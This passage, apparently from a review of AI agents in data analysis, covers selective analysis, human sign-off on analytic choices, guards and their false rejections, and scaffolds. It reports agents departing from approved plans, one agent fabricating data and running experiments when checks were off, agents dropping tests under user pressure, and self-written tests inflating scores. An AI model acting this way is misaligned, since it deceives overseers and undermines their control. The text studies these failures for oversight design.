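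When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their comparison set with Codex, the m-values ranked the human analyses in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93), which suggests that the ranking depends little on the choice of agent. But Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex resemble each other more than either resembles people, so their agreement doesn't make them a fair sample of reasonable analysts.

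Which conclusions look suspicious also depends on the analyses the agents tend to run. Their immigration results leaned negative, with the middle 95% between −5.3 and 2.9 standard errors. A human team that found a positive effect of 3 standard errors would therefore get an m-value below 0.05, but a team that found a negative effect of 5 would not. Both limits would probably have been higher if the comparison set had included more models based on migration flows.

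Even a perfect sample of what analysts do would not show which analysis is best. Suppose a flu outbreak lengthened stays in the weeks after the hospital changed its procedure, and only the four analyses in the top row of the table adjusted for it. Those four would be right, but their low m-value would count against them. A flawed analysis can also be typical. GPT-6 Astra chose leaking columns in all ten runs, so a leaking model was the typical result, and its m-value would not be low if the reviewer missed the leak.

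Some of the spread comes from agents measuring different quantities rather than disagreeing. When asked whether trading volume had changed, 90 of Gao and Xiao's agents measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year, while the other 60 measured it in shares and found a decline of nearly 5%. Both can be true, but mixing them in one distribution makes the m-value hard to interpret, so someone has to specify the exact quantity first. A low m-value can't show that an analyst's path was wrong, so it is best treated as a reason to ask why the analyst took it.

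### Preregistration and multiverse analysis

Scientists already had two main remedies for selective analysis. In preregistration, researchers commit to a hypothesis, measures and an analysis plan before collecting data. In multiverse analysis, they list the defensible options for each decision, run many combinations and report the whole range of results. For the hospital, preregistration would mean naming one of the 64 analyses in advance, and a multiverse analysis would mean reporting the results of all 64.

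Preregistration takes little effort and preserves the chosen test's error guarantee, but it only works if the plan is written before the analyst sees the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses this problem in studies where a language model generates or labels the data. A researcher can run such a study immediately and write the plan after seeing the result, so the paper proposes registering the analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet. An agent that already has the hospital's file could also analyze the data before writing its plan. The harness could withhold the file until the agent submits its plan, though this wouldn't help with public data that the model may have been trained on.

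A workflow also has to make the agent follow its plan. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many models as it had planned, while human teams ran 1.8 times as many. None of Codex's neutral plans stated a rule for reaching the verdict. A plan that fixes only some of the choices also leaves room for selection. When Miao and colleagues fixed the outcome and the measure of immigration in advance, agents with opposed personas still reported different effects.

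Multiverse analysis shows readers how much a result depends on the choice of analysis, without requiring anyone to pick the right one beforehand. But someone must still list the analyses to run. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif et al., 2026) points out that no multiverse is the correct one, and that many poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect. Agentic Bootstrap automates the list, which saves labour but leaves agents to decide which analyses to include.

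*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) combines a log of the agent's whole search with a final test on data held back until the search ends. This suits forecasting, Shin's example, because it doesn't matter how the agent found a method if the method works on new data. It helps less against a biased choice of measure, which can give the same slanted answer on the held-back data.

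A short list of alternatives may be enough for the hospital's manager. In a study with 48 participants, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed some people a single AI analysis with an extreme result and others several analyses of the same question. Those who saw several relied less on the extreme result and ended up closer to the middle of the range. Showing nine analyses instead of three brought little benefit. When asked what they would try next, participants rarely suggested a specific alternative, so an agent that shows other analyses only when the user asks will seldom show them.

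## Human sign-off on analytic decisions

People rarely ask an agent for alternatives, so a harness may have to require sign-off by showing them the choice and stopping the agent until they approve. For example, the hospital's agent might ask the manager whether patients who died should count towards the average length of stay, and wait for an answer before calculating anything.

Reading the final report is a weaker safeguard. By then the agent has made every choice, and the manager may read that stays fell by half a day without learning that the figure depends on how the agent treated deaths. Approving every line of code, on the other hand, requires constant attention, mostly to matters that can't change the conclusion, and a manager who doesn't read code can't judge them anyway.

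### Decisions worth stopping for

A decision deserves a stop if it could change the answer and the files don't settle it. In the comparison of stays before and after the new admission procedure, five decisions qualify:

| Decision | Question for the manager | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | Do you want to know whether stays are shorter now, or whether the procedure shortened them? | Whether the agent must account for other changes, such as a flu outbreak |
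| Exclusions | Should patients who died count? | Which patients the average describes |
| Missing data | Why do some patients have no discharge date? | Whether dropping them removes people who are still in hospital, often with the longest stays |
| Outcome definition | Does a stay begin on arrival or on the ward? | What the agent measures |
| Primary model | Can one patient appear more than once? | Whether the model must allow for related rows |

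Zhu (2026), in *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?*, recommends that agents ask people about the world they know and then work out what the answers mean for the analysis. For instance, an agent comparing someone's daily steps with their sleep could ask, without using statistical terms, whether days with very few steps were quiet days or days when the watch was off. The wearer knows the answer but might never think to mention it.

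*Towards Human-Guided, Data-Centric LLM Co-Pilots* (Saveliev, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives medical examples of mistakes an assistant can make when it doesn't consult a human. One assistant kept a column called "Alive Status" as an input, although the column nearly duplicated the outcome being predicted. It also used a patient's identity number as a predictor because it didn't recognize the number as an identifier.

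Few systems seem to consult the user on statistical decisions. Zhu reviewed 60 data-analysis applications and found only seven documented as having interaction guided by statistical principles, such as examining an assumption with the user. The review relied on papers and documentation, so it may have missed some features of this kind, and those it found may not work well.

### A decision card for one exclusion rule

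A harness can present each stop as a decision card, which gives the proposed choice, the alternatives, the rows affected and the result under each option. Suppose the hospital compares 200 patients from before the change with 200 from after it. The agent proposes leaving out everyone who died in hospital, because a death cuts a stay short:

| Option | Left out, before the change | Left out, after the change | Change in average stay |
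|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out all who died (proposed) | 10 | 20 | 0.2 days shorter |
| Leave out only those who died within a day | 2 | 12 | 0.3 days shorter |
| Keep everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 days shorter |

The new procedure looks best when the analysis includes every patient, because more patients died soon after arrival and their stays were short. The card shows that deaths doubled from 10 to 20. That could be chance, but the manager should know it before welcoming the shorter stays. A card that gave only the total, 30 of 400 patients, would have hidden the increase.

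A card also needs to show how many cases fall exactly on an exclusion limit. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, asked an agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to repeat a published study of 7,802 eyes treated for a retinal disease. One part of the study should have included 5,978 eyes. When the agent wrote its own plan, seven of nine runs included only 5,794, because the code used a strict inequality and dropped the 184 eyes exactly on the limit. The code ran without crashing, and 5,794 looks as plausible as 5,978. A card reading "184 eyes are exactly at the limit; keep them or drop them?" would let an eye doctor decide without reading any code.

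### Whether to hide the results

A manager who hopes for shorter stays can tell from the last column of the hospital's card which option to choose, and each option is defensible. Five cards with three options each allow 243 different analyses. If the manager sees the results and picks the most favourable option each time, sign-off becomes an officially approved form of selective analysis.

Approving the choice before seeing the results prevents this, as preregistration does, whereas approval afterwards shows only that somebody found the result acceptable. The agent must not see the results early either, since it could use them to decide which option to propose or which to leave off the card. Ordinary code should therefore calculate the last column only after the manager has chosen.

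The argument for showing the column is that strange results expose mistakes. In one of Wu and colleagues' runs, a coding error reversed a relationship, and the agent confidently reported that patients with better initial eyesight kept good vision for a shorter time. An eye doctor would probably question that finding immediately, but would not see it on a card that left out the results.

Hiding the results column until the manager commits to an option keeps most of both benefits. The harness then reveals all three results, and the report includes them all. If the results expose an error, the manager can still change the decision, and the harness records that the change came after the reveal. The row counts should stay visible throughout because the manager needs them to judge what the rule does, even though they hint at the result. This recommendation is based on the statistics of selection,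 not on an experiment with managers.

### When the code departs from the approved plan

Approving a decision doesn't ensure that the agent carries it out. Wu and colleagues also gave the agent a detailed plan written by researchers. According to their run-by-run results, seven of the eight completed runs then included the right number of eyes. In the plan, the researchers also instructed the agent to leave the number of injections out of the main model and explained why, but the agent often included it anyway. Partly as a result, four of the eight runs understated how much faster eyes with better initial vision reached a target level of sight, reporting a hazard ratio of 1.22 to 1.26 instead of 1.43.

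Plan quality was also a poor guide to code quality. Two of the best plans that the agent wrote for itself led to some of the worst analyses, while the least specific plan led to code that selected the right eyes. Nine plans are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a manager who approves a good plan can't assume the analysis will be good too.

A harness can reduce this risk by turning each approval into a condition that code can check. If the manager approves a list of inputs, a gate can compare it with the inputs in the fitted model. If the manager approves an exclusion rule, the gate can compare row counts.

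Wu and colleagues conclude that experts must verify formulas and exclusion rules before anyone reports the results. Their experiment supports the need for checking but didn't test whether experts would find the errors. The researchers found the errors by comparing each run with a published analysis, which an expert checking work on a new question wouldn't have.

### DiscoveryAgent's steering and human study

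DiscoveryAgent, the research system described in the section on reviewer agents, stops for a scientist's decision between rounds of research. It proposes several hypotheses, each with a justification and a plan, and the scientist accepts one, edits it, sends it back or writes another. The agent then works alone until the round ends. In a study of home insurance, an economist made about six decisions, which guided 160 requests to other agents.

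The economist repeatedly had to correct the agent when it went from describing patterns to claiming causes, which suggests that the stops were useful. However, the scientist chooses each hypothesis after seeing earlier results, often from the same data, so this kind of steering doesn't control the error rate of a later test. On a task about protein mutations, a version steered by a scientist had a median correlation of 0.551 between predicted and measured effects, compared with 0.531 for a version working alone. Queen and colleagues caution that the two versions also differed in their models and research budgets.

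They also tested whether an audit agent helps people find errors:

1. They generated a research paper from an early part of the protein study.
2. A language model inserted 36 errors that misreported the code or the logs. The researchers had already discarded candidates that were too easy or almost impossible to find.
3. They randomly divided eight people into two groups and gave each person an hour to review the paper.
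4. One group had the paper and the code, with no AI tools. The other also had the saved checkpoints and an audit agent that could search everything.

| | Code, without AI | With the audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported | 21 | 33 |
| Reported problems that matched an inserted error | 1 | 14 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |

The paper's claim that people with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors as people without AI comes from the last row. The ratio is fragile, because one more valid finding in the group without AI would have cut it to seven. A finding counted as valid only if it matched an inserted error, so some of the other 39 reports may have identified real faults. Even with the agent, the average participant found only about a tenth of the inserted errors.

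The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the audit agent. The group with the agent also had the checkpoints, and some inserted errors may have been visible only in the checkpoints. The other group couldn't use even an ordinary coding assistant, so the benefit may come from having any capable AI search the files. It's also unclear how much the people contributed, because an auditor working alone caught nearly all the false claims in a separate test, though it had a ready-made list to check.

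The study's greatest limitation for sign-off is that the errors were in the paper rather than the analysis, so it can't show whether people would notice a bad exclusion rule that the paper described accurately.

### Whether a person who is asked will look

Sign-off relies on people examining the decisions they have to approve. They may not do so, and one reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

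In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professionals check analyses that an AI had prepared. To put the participants on guard, the researchers included a deliberate mistake in a practice task. Participants then completed 52 reviews, 39 of them of faulty analyses. In at least five of those 39, the researchers did not record the participant noticing a problem.

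In 41 reviews, participants began by reading the AI's explanation or code to see what it had done. They often turned to the data only after something looked wrong. This is efficient, but reviewers have little reason to check the data when the procedure looks sensible. One participant at first doubted a wrong result, but accepted it after reading the AI's explanation and code alongside the data. An explanation can therefore reassure reviewers when they should be examining it, so a decision card might work better with the row counts above the agent's reasons.

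Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, tested whether a better interface helps. Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python each completed six tasks, two with each of three interfaces. The first interface was an ordinary chat. The second divided the work into steps, each with assumptions that the user could edit. The third presented editable assumptions, a plan and code for the whole task. The researchers chose tasks that the AI always got wrong without help.

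Participants felt significantly more in control with the two editable interfaces and found checking easier. But in 31 of the 108 tasks, they said they had finished while errors remained. This happened in 13 of 36 tasks with the chat, 10 with the editable plan and 8 with the steps. These differences could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that people missed fewer errors with the editable interfaces.

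These people were better placed to catch mistakes than most managers would be. They could read the code, knew their job was to find mistakes, and had a researcher watching them. The AI models were old. Current ones would avoid many of the same mistakes, but having fewer mistakes to find could make people less careful. A manager who has approved 50 sound decisions in a row has little reason to study the next one. Neither study measured this effect.

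Newer designs give people more ways to intervene. *AdaLens* (2026) presents a long analysis as a visual storyline that an analyst can follow and redirect, and its designers developed it with three researchers who already used analysis agents. *Agentic Dashboards* (2026) proposes that designers decide in advance which choices an agent may make alone. Zhu describes two other systems, MUSE and ProCARE. MUSE warns about questionable treatment of data, such as deleting every record with a missing value, and lets the user choose a repair. ProCARE lets users revise a study plan before it runs, which is the right time for sign-off. All of these designs make it easier for people to check an analysis, but they don't guarantee that people will.

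### Fewer stops, ranked by consequence

The usual remedy for fatigue is to ask for sign-off less often, and only on decisions that matter. A harness could run the alternatives in the background and stop only when their results differ widely. To keep the choice blind, it could show the manager that the results differ by up to 0.3 days without revealing which option gives the larger drop.

The number of rows affected would be a poor basis for the ranking. In Wu and colleagues' study, losing 184 eyes from the data hardly changed the results, and the median time to reach the target stayed at about two years. Adding the number of injections to the model removed no rows but could lower the hazard ratio by more than a tenth. A doctor with time for only one card should have been shown the one about injections.

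Ranking works only for alternatives the agent has thought of. If it misunderstands a column, it may have no second option to compare, and the spread will look like zero. Every analysis should therefore start with a few questions, whatever the ranking, including what the result is for and what each important column means. Code can prompt some of these questions, as DSFlow does when a request names a missing column.

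The harness also has to put each question to someone who can answer it. The manager knows why discharge dates are missing but probably can't choose between two statistical models, so the question about models should go to a statistician, or the harness should use a fixed default. The harness must accept "I don't know" as an answer. Zhu points out that sometimes nobody available has the information, and the agent should then narrow its claim instead of guessing.

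Changing an earlier answer should also be easy. In Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study, editing an early assumption erased the user's later edits, so some participants avoided going back. A harness could instead keep the later approvals and mark the ones the change affects, so the manager has to reconsider only those.

Zhu suggests testing whether a question is worth the interruption by comparing the same agent with and without the user's answer, and recording how much effort the answer took. For the hospital, that would mean planting a bad exclusion rule, varying the number of cards, and counting how often managers reject the rule.

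## Valid analyses that fixed rules reject, and other costs

A false rejection occurs when a check blocks valid work. The fewer errors the agent makes, the larger the share of a guard's alarms that are false rejections, as the earlier example of 200 analyses showed. When errors are very rare, most of a guard's alarms can be false even if it hardly ever blocks valid work.

Suppose a guard catches 90% of faulty operations and wrongly blocks only 1% of valid ones. The table shows the results for three agents that each perform 10,000 operations:

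| Faulty operations | Faulty operations blocked | Valid operations blocked | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 92% |

The guard catches the same share *d* of faulty operations and blocks the same share *f* of valid ones in every row. Most of its alarms are false when faulty operations make up less than *f*/(*f* + *d*) of all operations, or 1.1% here.

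Small false-rejection rates also add up over a long analysis. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrongly rejected, an analysis of 50 valid steps has about a 40% chance of at least one false rejection, assuming the rejections are independent. They often aren't, because a fixed rule rejects the same kind of valid work every time. A hospital with small datasets might get a false rejection in every project, while a company with millions of rows never gets one.

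### A scan with 348 alarms and no leaks

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can build AI agents for businesses. Before any scored run, a program searched everything the builder agent could see for signs of leaked private test material. It raised 348 alarms across seven tasks, but people read each one in context and found no real leak. For instance, the program had flagged the phrase "ground truth", which agents used for test cases they had made up.

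The researchers had deliberately set the scan to raise too many alarms and left the decisions to people, so it worked as intended. It looked for exposed benchmark material rather than holdout rows in the training data, so we can't use it to estimate how often a guard like Roth's is wrong. But if a harness had used the same scan to block work automatically, it would have stopped the agents up to 348 times without good reason.

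### Sound analyses that break a rule

Small clinical datasets are the most important hard case. In the hospital's holdout of eight patients, reversing the order of one pair changes the AUC by 0.07. Setting those eight aside also removes a fifth of the data from model building. Methodologists who work on clinical prediction therefore often prefer bootstrap validation, which uses every patient:

1. Fit the model to all 40 patients and score it on the same 40. Suppose the AUC is 0.84.
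2. Draw 40 patients at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and repeat the whole modelling procedure on this sample.
3. Score the new model on its own sample and on the original 40 patients. The difference estimates how much a model's score rises when it is tested on its training data.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times and subtract the average difference from the first score. If the average is 0.09, the corrected AUC is 0.75.

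A rule that requires an untouched holdout rejects this analysis. The analysis is sound because it measures the inflation and removes it, provided that step 2 repeats every choice that used the outcomes. In Roth's library, `fit` would presumably reject both the full table and the resampled tables, since none of them came from `split`.

Roth makes some allowance for small datasets. Below about 30 rows, `split` leaves the test data empty, and `assess` reports an average over runs in which each patient serves once as the test case. For 30 to 199 rows, Roth recommends cross-validation with at most three models, and considers the full procedure feasible only with 200 or more. Even then, the number of rows can overstate how many inputs the data will support. Roth cites a rule of thumb of 10 to 20 events per input for logistic regression, so if 15 of the 40 patients needed intensive care, the data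 would support only about one input.

Unit conversions are a simpler case. Suppose a ward recorded temperatures in Fahrenheit and the agent converts them to Celsius before the split. A rule that all preparation must follow the split rejects this, even though each new value depends only on its own row and no information passes between patients. In Roth's library, the agent can convert them in ordinary Python first, because `split` accepts any table. Converting after the split could cause more trouble, since the changed values would give the table a new fingerprint that `fit` doesn't recognise.

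A guard can avoid this false rejection by allowing steps that process each row separately, a distinction that Yang and colleagues' analyser already makes. It would still reject some valid steps. For example, an agent might infer a column's unit from its median, which uses every row. One holdout patient could then technically affect the training data, but the score would be no less trustworthy.

Some methods legitimately use test inputs without their outcomes. Suppose the hospital wants predictions for 30 patients who have already arrived. The agent can use their pulse readings to adjust for a new monitor that reads slightly high. Roth's `prepare` and `fit` would both reject the test data. The analysis is sound if the readings will also be available when the hospital uses the model, and if the agent claims accuracy only for patients who arrive in such batches, not for one who arrives alone.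 If the competition handed out all the test inputs at once, MLE-STAR's checker may also have changed a valid step when it stopped a program from using them to calculate medians.

In online learning, a model trains on data as they arrive. It predicts each patient's outcome, records whether the prediction was right once the outcome is known, and then trains on that patient. Every patient is first test data and then training data, which breaks the rule against training on the holdout. The evaluation is still fair because the model made each prediction before the outcome was known.

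In federated learning, several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. A guard that requires one table from one `split` can't approve this, although each hospital can keep its own holdout. A patient who has visited two hospitals may appear in the training data at one and the holdout at the other, which is harder to check. Roth places online and federated learning outside the scope of the grammar.

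Bayesian analyses are hard to fit into an error budget because they produce no p-value for a harness like Sargsyan's to compare with its threshold. They combine prior beliefs with the data and might report a 93% probability that the new admission procedure shortened stays. Such an analysis can be sound given its stated assumptions, but the agent must not subtract 93% from 100% and submit 0.07 as a p-value.

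Some Bayesian results can go through an e-value gate instead. Take the earlier comparison of paired patients, and suppose the new patient has the shorter stay in 12 of 14 pairs. The null hypothesis is that this happens half the time. If the alternative treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, the Bayes factor, which compares how well the two hypotheses predicted the data, is:

2¹⁴ / (15 × 91) ≈ 12.0

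Here 91 is the number of ways to choose the two pairs with longer stays. The Bayes factor averages exactly 1 under this null hypothesis, so it is a valid e-value, and its value of 12.0 passes the threshold of 10 for α = 0.1. This works because the null hypothesis fully specifies the probabilities. If it left some unspecified, the agent would need to show that the e-value condition still holds.

An intended cross join, which pairs every row of one table with every row of another, looks exactly like a join with a forgotten key. Suppose the hospital wants the average number of emergency admissions per ward per day, for 5 wards over 14 days. The admissions table contains 42 patients but covers only 30 of the 70 ward-days, because nobody arrived on the others. Dividing by 30 gives 1.4, but the correct average is 42/70, or 0.6. To include the ward-days with no admissions, the agent must pair every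 ward with every day. Yan and colleagues' rule blocks this until the agent states that the join should return all combinations, so the false rejection adds one step.

### Testing Roth's claim

Roth writes that "no valid workflow is rejected" within the grammar's scope, which is supervised learning on a complete dataset that is available when the agent splits it. The claim is false if "valid" means that the analysis gives a trustworthy answer. Two counterexamples are comparing a finished model with a fixed baseline on one holdout, which the library blocks, and bootstrap validation on 40 patients.

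Roth's formal specification defines a valid workflow as one whose types connect and whose guards pass. The claim that the library rejects only invalid workflows is therefore true by definition, and isn't evidence about how much good work the library blocks.

An agent can still make the valid comparison through the gap in `predict` described earlier, but closing that gap would also block the comparison.

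### Thresholdout, a holdout for repeated use

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a controlled way to use a holdout more than once. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, holds the data and answers the agent's questions, such as "How accurate is this model?" It has a threshold *T* and a budget *B*, and works as follows:

1. It calculates the answer on the training data and on the holdout.
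2. If the two differ by less than *T* plus some random noise, it returns the training answer.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added, and reduces the budget by 1.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 0.04 and a budget of 2, a session might go like this:

| Model | Training accuracy | Holdout accuracy | Answer to the agent | Budget left |
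|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.79 | None | 0 |

For models 1 and 3, the agent learns only that the training score was about right. For models 2 and 4, it learns that the training score was too high, but the noise hides the exact holdout score. The noise also limits how much any single holdout row can influence the answers, a property called differential privacy. The agent therefore can't easily fit its next model to quirks in those rows.

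Dwork and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 10,000 training rows, 10,000 holdout rows and 10,000 columns of random numbers. A simulated analyst kept columns whose correlation with the outcome agreed in both datasets, then built a model from 500 of them. None of the columns could predict the outcome, so the true accuracy was 50%, but the accuracy measured on the reused holdout was over 63%. With Thresholdout, the measured accuracy stayed close to 50%. In a second experiment, 20 of the columns were weakly correlated with the outcome, and the analyst could still find a good model using Thresholdout.

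The guarantee needs far more data than the experiment used. Suppose the agent asks *m* questions and wants every answer to be within τ of the truth with probability 1 − β. One of the conditions that Dwork and colleagues prove sufficient works out, for settings like those below, as:

*n* ≥ 1,536 × *B* × ln(4*m*/β) / τ²

For 100 questions, a budget of 10, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this requires about 14 million holdout rows. If the agent had fixed all 100 questions in advance, an ordinary holdout of about 415 rows would have been enough. The constants in the formula are loose, and Dwork and colleagues don't intend them for direct use, but the hospital's eight rows are clearly far too few. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes an alternative that can test a wider range of hypotheses.

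Thresholdout lets analysts reuse a holdout, and Roth describes the usual single-use rule as the limiting case in which no reuse is allowed. However, its answers are less exact, and a session can end early. Like an ordinary holdout, it can't expose a column, such as days in hospital, that leaks the outcome.

### Delay, price and lost performance

Checks don't always make an agent slower or more expensive. RADAR was cheaper and faster than its main competitors, though it did worse on DABStep's easy questions. Some checks reduced accuracy or statistical power. DSFlow overrode 2 of 20 valid linear models, and LORD missed more than half of the true effects that an uncorrected threshold found.

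AppSci-Bench provides a rare measurement of delay. Srivastava and colleagues ran three models in their own harness, where one agent plans the work and a second writes the code, and in the coding harness sold by each model's developer. The score takes the worst result from three separate builds for each test case and averages these. The table uses each harness's better setting for the score:

| Model | Build time, research harness | Build time, developer's harness | Score, research harness | Score, developer's harness |
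|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47 minutes | 25 minutes | 55.7 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 minutes | 14 minutes | 39.9 | 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 11.9 | 33.3 |

Part of the difference came from splitting the work. In 29 of 292 builds in the research harness, the planning agent failed to pass on the name of a field that the coding agent needed. But the comparison is uneven, because Claude Code used 1.5 to 3 times as many tokens (the units of text that determine the price). In one setting where Opus 5 used about the same number in both, it scored higher in the research harness, by 55.7 to 51.7. The harness's disadvantages here also come from dividing the work between agents, not from checking it.

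In the same study, requiring agents to write their own tests and improve their product until it passed had no detectable effect on the final scores. In 65% of builds, the agent reached a nearly perfect score on its own tests, on average by the third round or earlier. Across 13 builds with Opus 4.8, the score on the agent's own tests rose by an average of 16.9 points, while the independent score rose by 3.2. A gate that relies on tests written by the agent may therefore add work without stopping many errors.

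### Whether stronger models still need the structure

A fixed way of working, often called a scaffold, might help weak models and hold strong ones back. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered a milder prediction, that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models. The study compared three scaffolds across five models on GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants. One scaffold let the model alternate freely between reasoning and acting, and the other two required a separate planning stage.

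Contrary to the prediction, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model tested, gained the most from structure on the harder questions. The multi-agent scaffold's advantage didn't extend to GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the model's family mattered more than its strength.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) gives some support to the opposite view. It had strong models write scaffolds for other models. Stronger recipients made fewer errors to fix and had more correct behaviour to disrupt, so the scaffolds had to intervene more selectively. Even so, the best scaffolds fixed about 83% of the original errors. Accuracy was higher when ordinary code handled more of the questions, which suggests giving code the parts it can solve exactly and leaving the rest to the model.

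Results from machine-learning tasks are just as mixed. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), most single additions to a simple setup improved performance modestly, and only the full combination improved it more. In a more elaborate system, adding one component lowered performance by about 5.5 percentile points. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness could reverse the ranking of models on the same benchmark. The harness that produced the best answers was not always the one in which agents most reliably completed their tasks properly.

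Specialised guidance seems the most clearly useful. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found tentative evidence that scaffolds designed for particular benchmarks can outperform a general one. *NORA* (2026) describes an agent for geographical data whose harness includes a 529-line guide to choosing methods. Without the guide, the agent used random cross-validation in some tasks, which can put neighbouring places in both the training and test data. With the harness's automatic checks switched off, the agent once made up data without permission and ran experiments on them. These are individual examples, so they can't show how often the guide and the checks prevented such mistakes.

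Most of this evidence is about scaffolds that organise the work, and none of it measures how many valid analyses a guard blocked. It doesn't justify removing a guard just because the model has improved. But as errors become rarer, a larger share of the guard's alarms will be false, so the harness needs a good way to handle false alarms.

### Letting valid analyses through

A harness has three main alternatives to outright rejection:

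| Response | Effect on a valid analysis | What the harness gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the agent and continue | It runs immediately | Wrong analyses run too |
| Let the agent override the rule and log a reason | It runs after one more step | The agent judges its own exceptions |
| Send the case to a person | It waits for an answer | Time, and the person's attention |

A warning suits a rule whose violations usually do little harm, such as rescaling the data before splitting it. It is a poor way to protect the holdout, because the agent's exposure to the holdout score can't be undone.

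An override should cover one rule and one operation. Roth's `config(guards="off")` leaves a visible record in the code, but it switches off every guard, so an agent that needs an exception for a unit conversion can also use the holdout without limit. Yan and colleagues' rule for cross joins is better designed because the agent states its intention for a single query and every other rule still applies.

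Allowing overrides risks teaching an agent to rely on them. Within one session, it may reuse a reason that cleared the last error. If its developers reward finished analyses during training, each successful override also makes the next one more likely. Requiring a logged reason is weak protection, because a language model can write a plausible one for almost anything.

Agents may also drop a safeguard because a user asks. Srivastava and colleagues used simulated customers to pressure agents during a build. The agents held firm in 5 of 7 cases when a customer questioned a design choice without giving a reason, but gave way in all 6 cases when a customer suggested skipping the tests. The sample is small, but the results suggest that an agent shouldn't make the final decision on whether a check applies.

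Sending every case to a person avoids that problem but can take a lot of time. If the guard from the start of this section checked an agent that makes 10 errors in 10,000 operations, a person would review 109 alarms to find 9 errors. At five minutes per alarm, the review would take about nine hours, or an hour per error. The reviewer would also get used to approving flagged operations.

A reasonable compromise is to let the agent override a rule when someone can undo the effects, but require a person to approve any use of the holdout or change to the error budget. Someone should also check a random sample of the overrides. If most overrides of a rule are valid and give the same reason, the rule needs rewriting. For example, a statistician could approve bootstrap validation for all small datasets, so that the agent no longer needs an override to use it.

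The sample should include rejections that the agent did not contest. Bao and colleagues' agent discarded good columns after false alarms, and a log of overrides would not have recorded that loss.
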